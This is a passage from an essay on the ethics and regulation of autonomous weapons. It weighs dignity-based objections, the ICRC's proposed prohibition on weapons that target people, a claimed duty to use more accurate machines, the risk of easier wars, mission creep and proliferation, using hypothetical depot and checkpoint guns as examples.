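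Heyns asks for less. He wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before each shot. It could be enough for people to program the weapon and have a real opportunity to override it. He imagines a weapon that enters a building full of civilians and attacks only an enemy commander whom a person has identified. He could accept this because a human chose the target, the space is confined and the attack follows soon after launch. A checkpoint gun might also pass his test if its guard had time to stop it, but it would fail both his test and Asaro's if it fired before anybody could intervene.

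The objection gives a good reason not to let a machine choose people to kill based on a description, and no improvement in the test results would weaken it. But it can't be proved, and someone who cares only about the number of deaths will reject it.

### When nobody is on board

The depot gun fires at drones, which carry nobody whose life a person should have considered before the shot. Heyns limits his argument to force against people. Asaro would ban autonomous weapons in general, but says states could debate exemptions for missile defence and for reactive armour, which protects a vehicle by exploding outwards against an incoming warhead.

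The gun could still kill somebody by mistake, such as the pilot who strayed into closed airspace. Heyns considers incidental deaths an even clearer case of treating people as objects. But he also distinguishes weapons from self-driving cars, which may kill people although their designers meant them not to. The depot gun's designers also meant it not to kill people, so the pilot's death resembles a car accident more than an execution. His death is a reason to demand a very low error rate and to compensate his family, but it doesn't show that every error rate is too high.

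A drone that hunts tanks is different because its designers know that a tank has a crew and that attacking it normally kills them. If it is wrong for a machine to select a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable for it to select one inside a tank.

### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons by type of target. It has proposed a treaty provision prohibiting those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile, the stored description of what to attack, represents a person in some other way. A second provision would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

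| Weapon | Dignity objection | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Depot gun firing at attack drones | Does not apply | Allowed within limits |
| Drones hunting crewed tanks | Applies to the crews | Allowed within limits |
| Checkpoint gun firing at armed people | Applies | Prohibited |
| Checkpoint gun firing at civilian cars that don't stop | Applies to the people inside | Prohibited, because a car is not military by nature |

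The ICRC allows autonomous weapons to attack tanks because it is mainly concerned about the risk of unlawful attacks, which is lower for a tank than for a vehicle that may have gone back to civilian use. An autonomous weapon aimed at people could also violate the rule against giving no quarter, which means refusing to leave survivors. If police used one, they would probably violate human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort.

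The organisation has also appealed to morality. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also says states must prohibit weapons that target people, and criticises the Geneva text for not addressing them. It warns that delegates' focus on legal compliance may lead them to neglect the wider importance of human control. The imaginary checkpoint gun illustrates this concern, since it could comply with the law better than soldiers do and still kill people whom nobody had considered.

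Anyone who accepts the dignity objection should want a stricter rule than the ICRC's, one that forbids machines from choosing any target with people in it. The stricter rule would still permit the depot gun and most missile defence, but not autonomous attacks on tanks, warships or crewed aircraft. Armies would presumably resist it, because those are among the targets they most want to destroy. The ICRC's rule is a reasonable compromise, but the dignity objection alone doesn't explain which targets that rule allows.

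### A duty to use the more accurate weapon

The opposing moral argument is that refusing to use a certified weapon could be wrong. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might obey the law of war better than soldiers, because they don't panic or take revenge, and they can hold fire at the risk of being destroyed when a soldier would shoot first to stay alive. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids. Heyns reports that some lawyers conclude armies might be obliged to use such a machine if it existed. Human rights groups have similarly argued that armies with precision bombs should use them in place of less accurate ones.

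In her Technology and Society article, Cummings makes the milder claim that there would be an obligation to use autonomous weapons against moving targets if they proved superior to humans. She calls such superiority a very high bar that they had not reached.

The argument for a duty has four premises:

1. An attacker must choose the feasible method that harms the fewest civilians, if it achieves the same military result.
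2. For some attacks, a certified weapon would harm fewer civilians than a soldier.
3. No other feasible method would do as well.
4. Nothing about using a machine is bad enough to outweigh the lives it saves.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which is close to the existing duty to take precautions. But it applies only once somebody has decided to attack. A commander with an accurate weapon may still have good reasons not to use force at all.

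The second is plausible for drones but doubtful for people. Asaro objects that telling civilians from fighters isn't like sorting objects into two boxes. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which means their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man with a rifle near the checkpoint may be about to attack the soldiers or protecting his shop from looters. Testers would need to know which before they could score the gun's decision, and the gun's sensors may not detect anything that distinguishes the two cases. Conroy believes autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do, but worries that armies have too little interest in paying for the controls needed for this.

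Asaro replies to the third premise that a machine that recognises civilians better than soldiers do could advise the soldiers instead of replacing them. Suppose a soldier would wrongly fire on 10 of every 100 civilians who look threatening, and the gun would fire on 4. If the gun needed the soldier's approval for each shot, and their mistakes were independent, it would fire on 4 of every 1,000. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because people tend to defer to machines. But even if the soldier approved every shot, the gun would fire on no more civilians than it would alone. The soldier could also operate the gun remotely from a safe place, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes.

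But they would also spare every attacker whom either of them failed to recognise, and soldiers at the checkpoint could die as a result. With a jet-powered drone, there may be no time to consult anybody. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for fast drones and weakest for people at a checkpoint, since the dignity objection applies only to the people.

Heyns rejects the fourth premise. He argues that the right to life protects a life with dignity, not just biological survival, so the number of lives saved can't settle the matter. If soldiers would kill ten civilians at the checkpoint in a year and the gun would kill four, Heyns would have to tell six families that their relatives died so that a human being could make the decision. He could answer that the count leaves out enemy soldiers whom people would have spared, as Stigler did, but it also leaves out people whom soldiers kill out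 of revenge. If six deaths are too many to accept for the sake of human judgement, the objection has limits. Still, an army can't claim to face this choice until it has shown that a machine adviser with a human veto wouldn't save those six people too.

### Easier wars

The dignity objection doesn't apply to the depot gun, but objections based on the long-term consequences of autonomous weapons may still apply. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that arguments for a ban needn't be limited to lethal weapons, because other weapons may also threaten peace and stability.

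People are reluctant to fight partly because they don't want to die, lose relatives or kill anyone. In his 2013 report, Heyns argues that sending machines weakens all three motives, so that war could become a largely financial or diplomatic question for governments. Deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people. If autonomous weapons reduced the deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 600, but a country fought four wars in a decade instead of two, the total would rise from 2,000 to 2,400. Trials of a weapon can't measure this effect, because they count mistakes per attack and not how often governments go to war.

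The evidence for this effect is thin. Heyns points to remotely piloted drones, which governments have used for killings outside recognised battlefields, but this doesn't show how many of those attacks they would otherwise have made with crewed aircraft or soldiers. The same objection could also be made to body armour, which makes war less dangerous for the side that wears it. Heyns replies that reducing soldiers' risk differs from removing it entirely. His reply holds for a war fought only by machines, but soldiers at the depot would still face considerable danger.

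A defensive gun may still make a government more willing to go to war, because a government whose depots are safe has less to fear from retaliation. Machines might also start a war that no government wanted. Asaro compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading sped up a fall of about 1,000 points in American share prices.

Cummings concedes that certified weapons could make governments less inclined towards diplomacy, and so wants as much attention paid to who approves the targets as to how well the weapon finds them. This is a weak remedy if the official who approves the targets also wants the war. A certificate could instead apply only in conflicts that parliament has approved, and lapse unless parliament renews its approval. This wouldn't guarantee a wise debate, but it would stop a government from sending certified weapons somewhere new without a public one.

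### From drones to people

An army that certifies a gun against drones may later want to use it against people. The historical evidence for this worry is better than the evidence that autonomous weapons will make war easier. Heyns notes that aircraft and drones were both first used in war for surveillance, and that people ruled out using them to attack until the advantage became too tempting. The U.S. Army's change of mind about Patriot's automatic mode is another example. Even treaties can lose support. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of Russian threats.

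These examples don't show how often limits fail, because nobody has counted the limits that held. Asaro points out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions haven't eliminated those weapons, but have made them less profitable to produce and harder to use without repercussions. He also warns against judging each extension separately. The gun might first fire at drones, then at vehicles that launch drones, then at people who carry drones, and each step can seem small to somebody who has accepted the previous one.

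Certification could make this easier, because an authority that is allowed to widen a certificate will face pressure to do so, as the faster American approvals for counter-drone weapons suggest. The best remedy is to limit what the authority can approve. The legislature could forbid it to certify any weapon that selects people, whatever the test results. The army would then need a new law before it could have such a weapon certified.

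Physical limits, such as a steel stop that keeps the barrel well above the horizon, would also help. The stop would make the gun nearly useless against people on flat ground, but it would also let low-flying drones through. Mechanics could remove the stop, so removing it should end the certificate and lead to punishment even if the gun never fires.

Heyns thinks a weapon's potential for misuse can justify banning it even if some uses are acceptable. He gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which an army could conceivably use lawfully in a particular case. By this reasoning, the authority should also consider how easily somebody could convert a weapon for misuse. If an operator can make an anti-drone turret track people by changing a setting, the turret is a poor candidate for a certificate, even if its error rate against drones is very low.

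### Copies without the tests

Other countries could copy the gun without certifying their copies. In 2013 Heyns expected them to develop their own autonomous weapons, with software that complied with the law to varying degrees. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an arms race that is already speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals may find them increasingly easy to get.

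There is good evidence that the basic technology spreads. Conroy lists Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar among the places where fighters have adapted commercial drones that use AI. She adds that poorer armies depend on whatever data networks and supply chains they can get from companies, governments or allies. These armies would probably also find it harder to pay for thousands of trials.

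It is much less clear that one army's restraint would stop the others. Russia built jet-powered drones without needing a Ukrainian example, and Cummings argues that formal bans don't stop rogue actors. But a respectable army's certificate could make autonomous weapons seem more acceptable, and a rival could cite the certificate while ignoring the trials behind it.

The army could prevent some kinds of copying. The law could forbid manufacturers to export the gun unless the buyer has an independent certifying authority and repeats the trials in its own conditions. Manufacturers could also design the gun not to fire by itself if somebody moves it away from its depot, which would make a captured gun less useful. Publishing the test methods, but not the weaknesses they revealed, would help countries that want to test properly but can't afford to develop the methods themselves.

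None of this would bind a rival that builds its own gun and doesn't want to test it. Only an agreement between states could, and the Geneva experts have until the end of 2028 to develop one. In the meantime, an army should consider what would happen if its enemies used the same kind of weapon with much worse software. A badly tested copy of the checkpoint gun could kill anyone who walked past it, while a similar copy of the depot gun would mainly endanger aircraft near the enemy's own depots.
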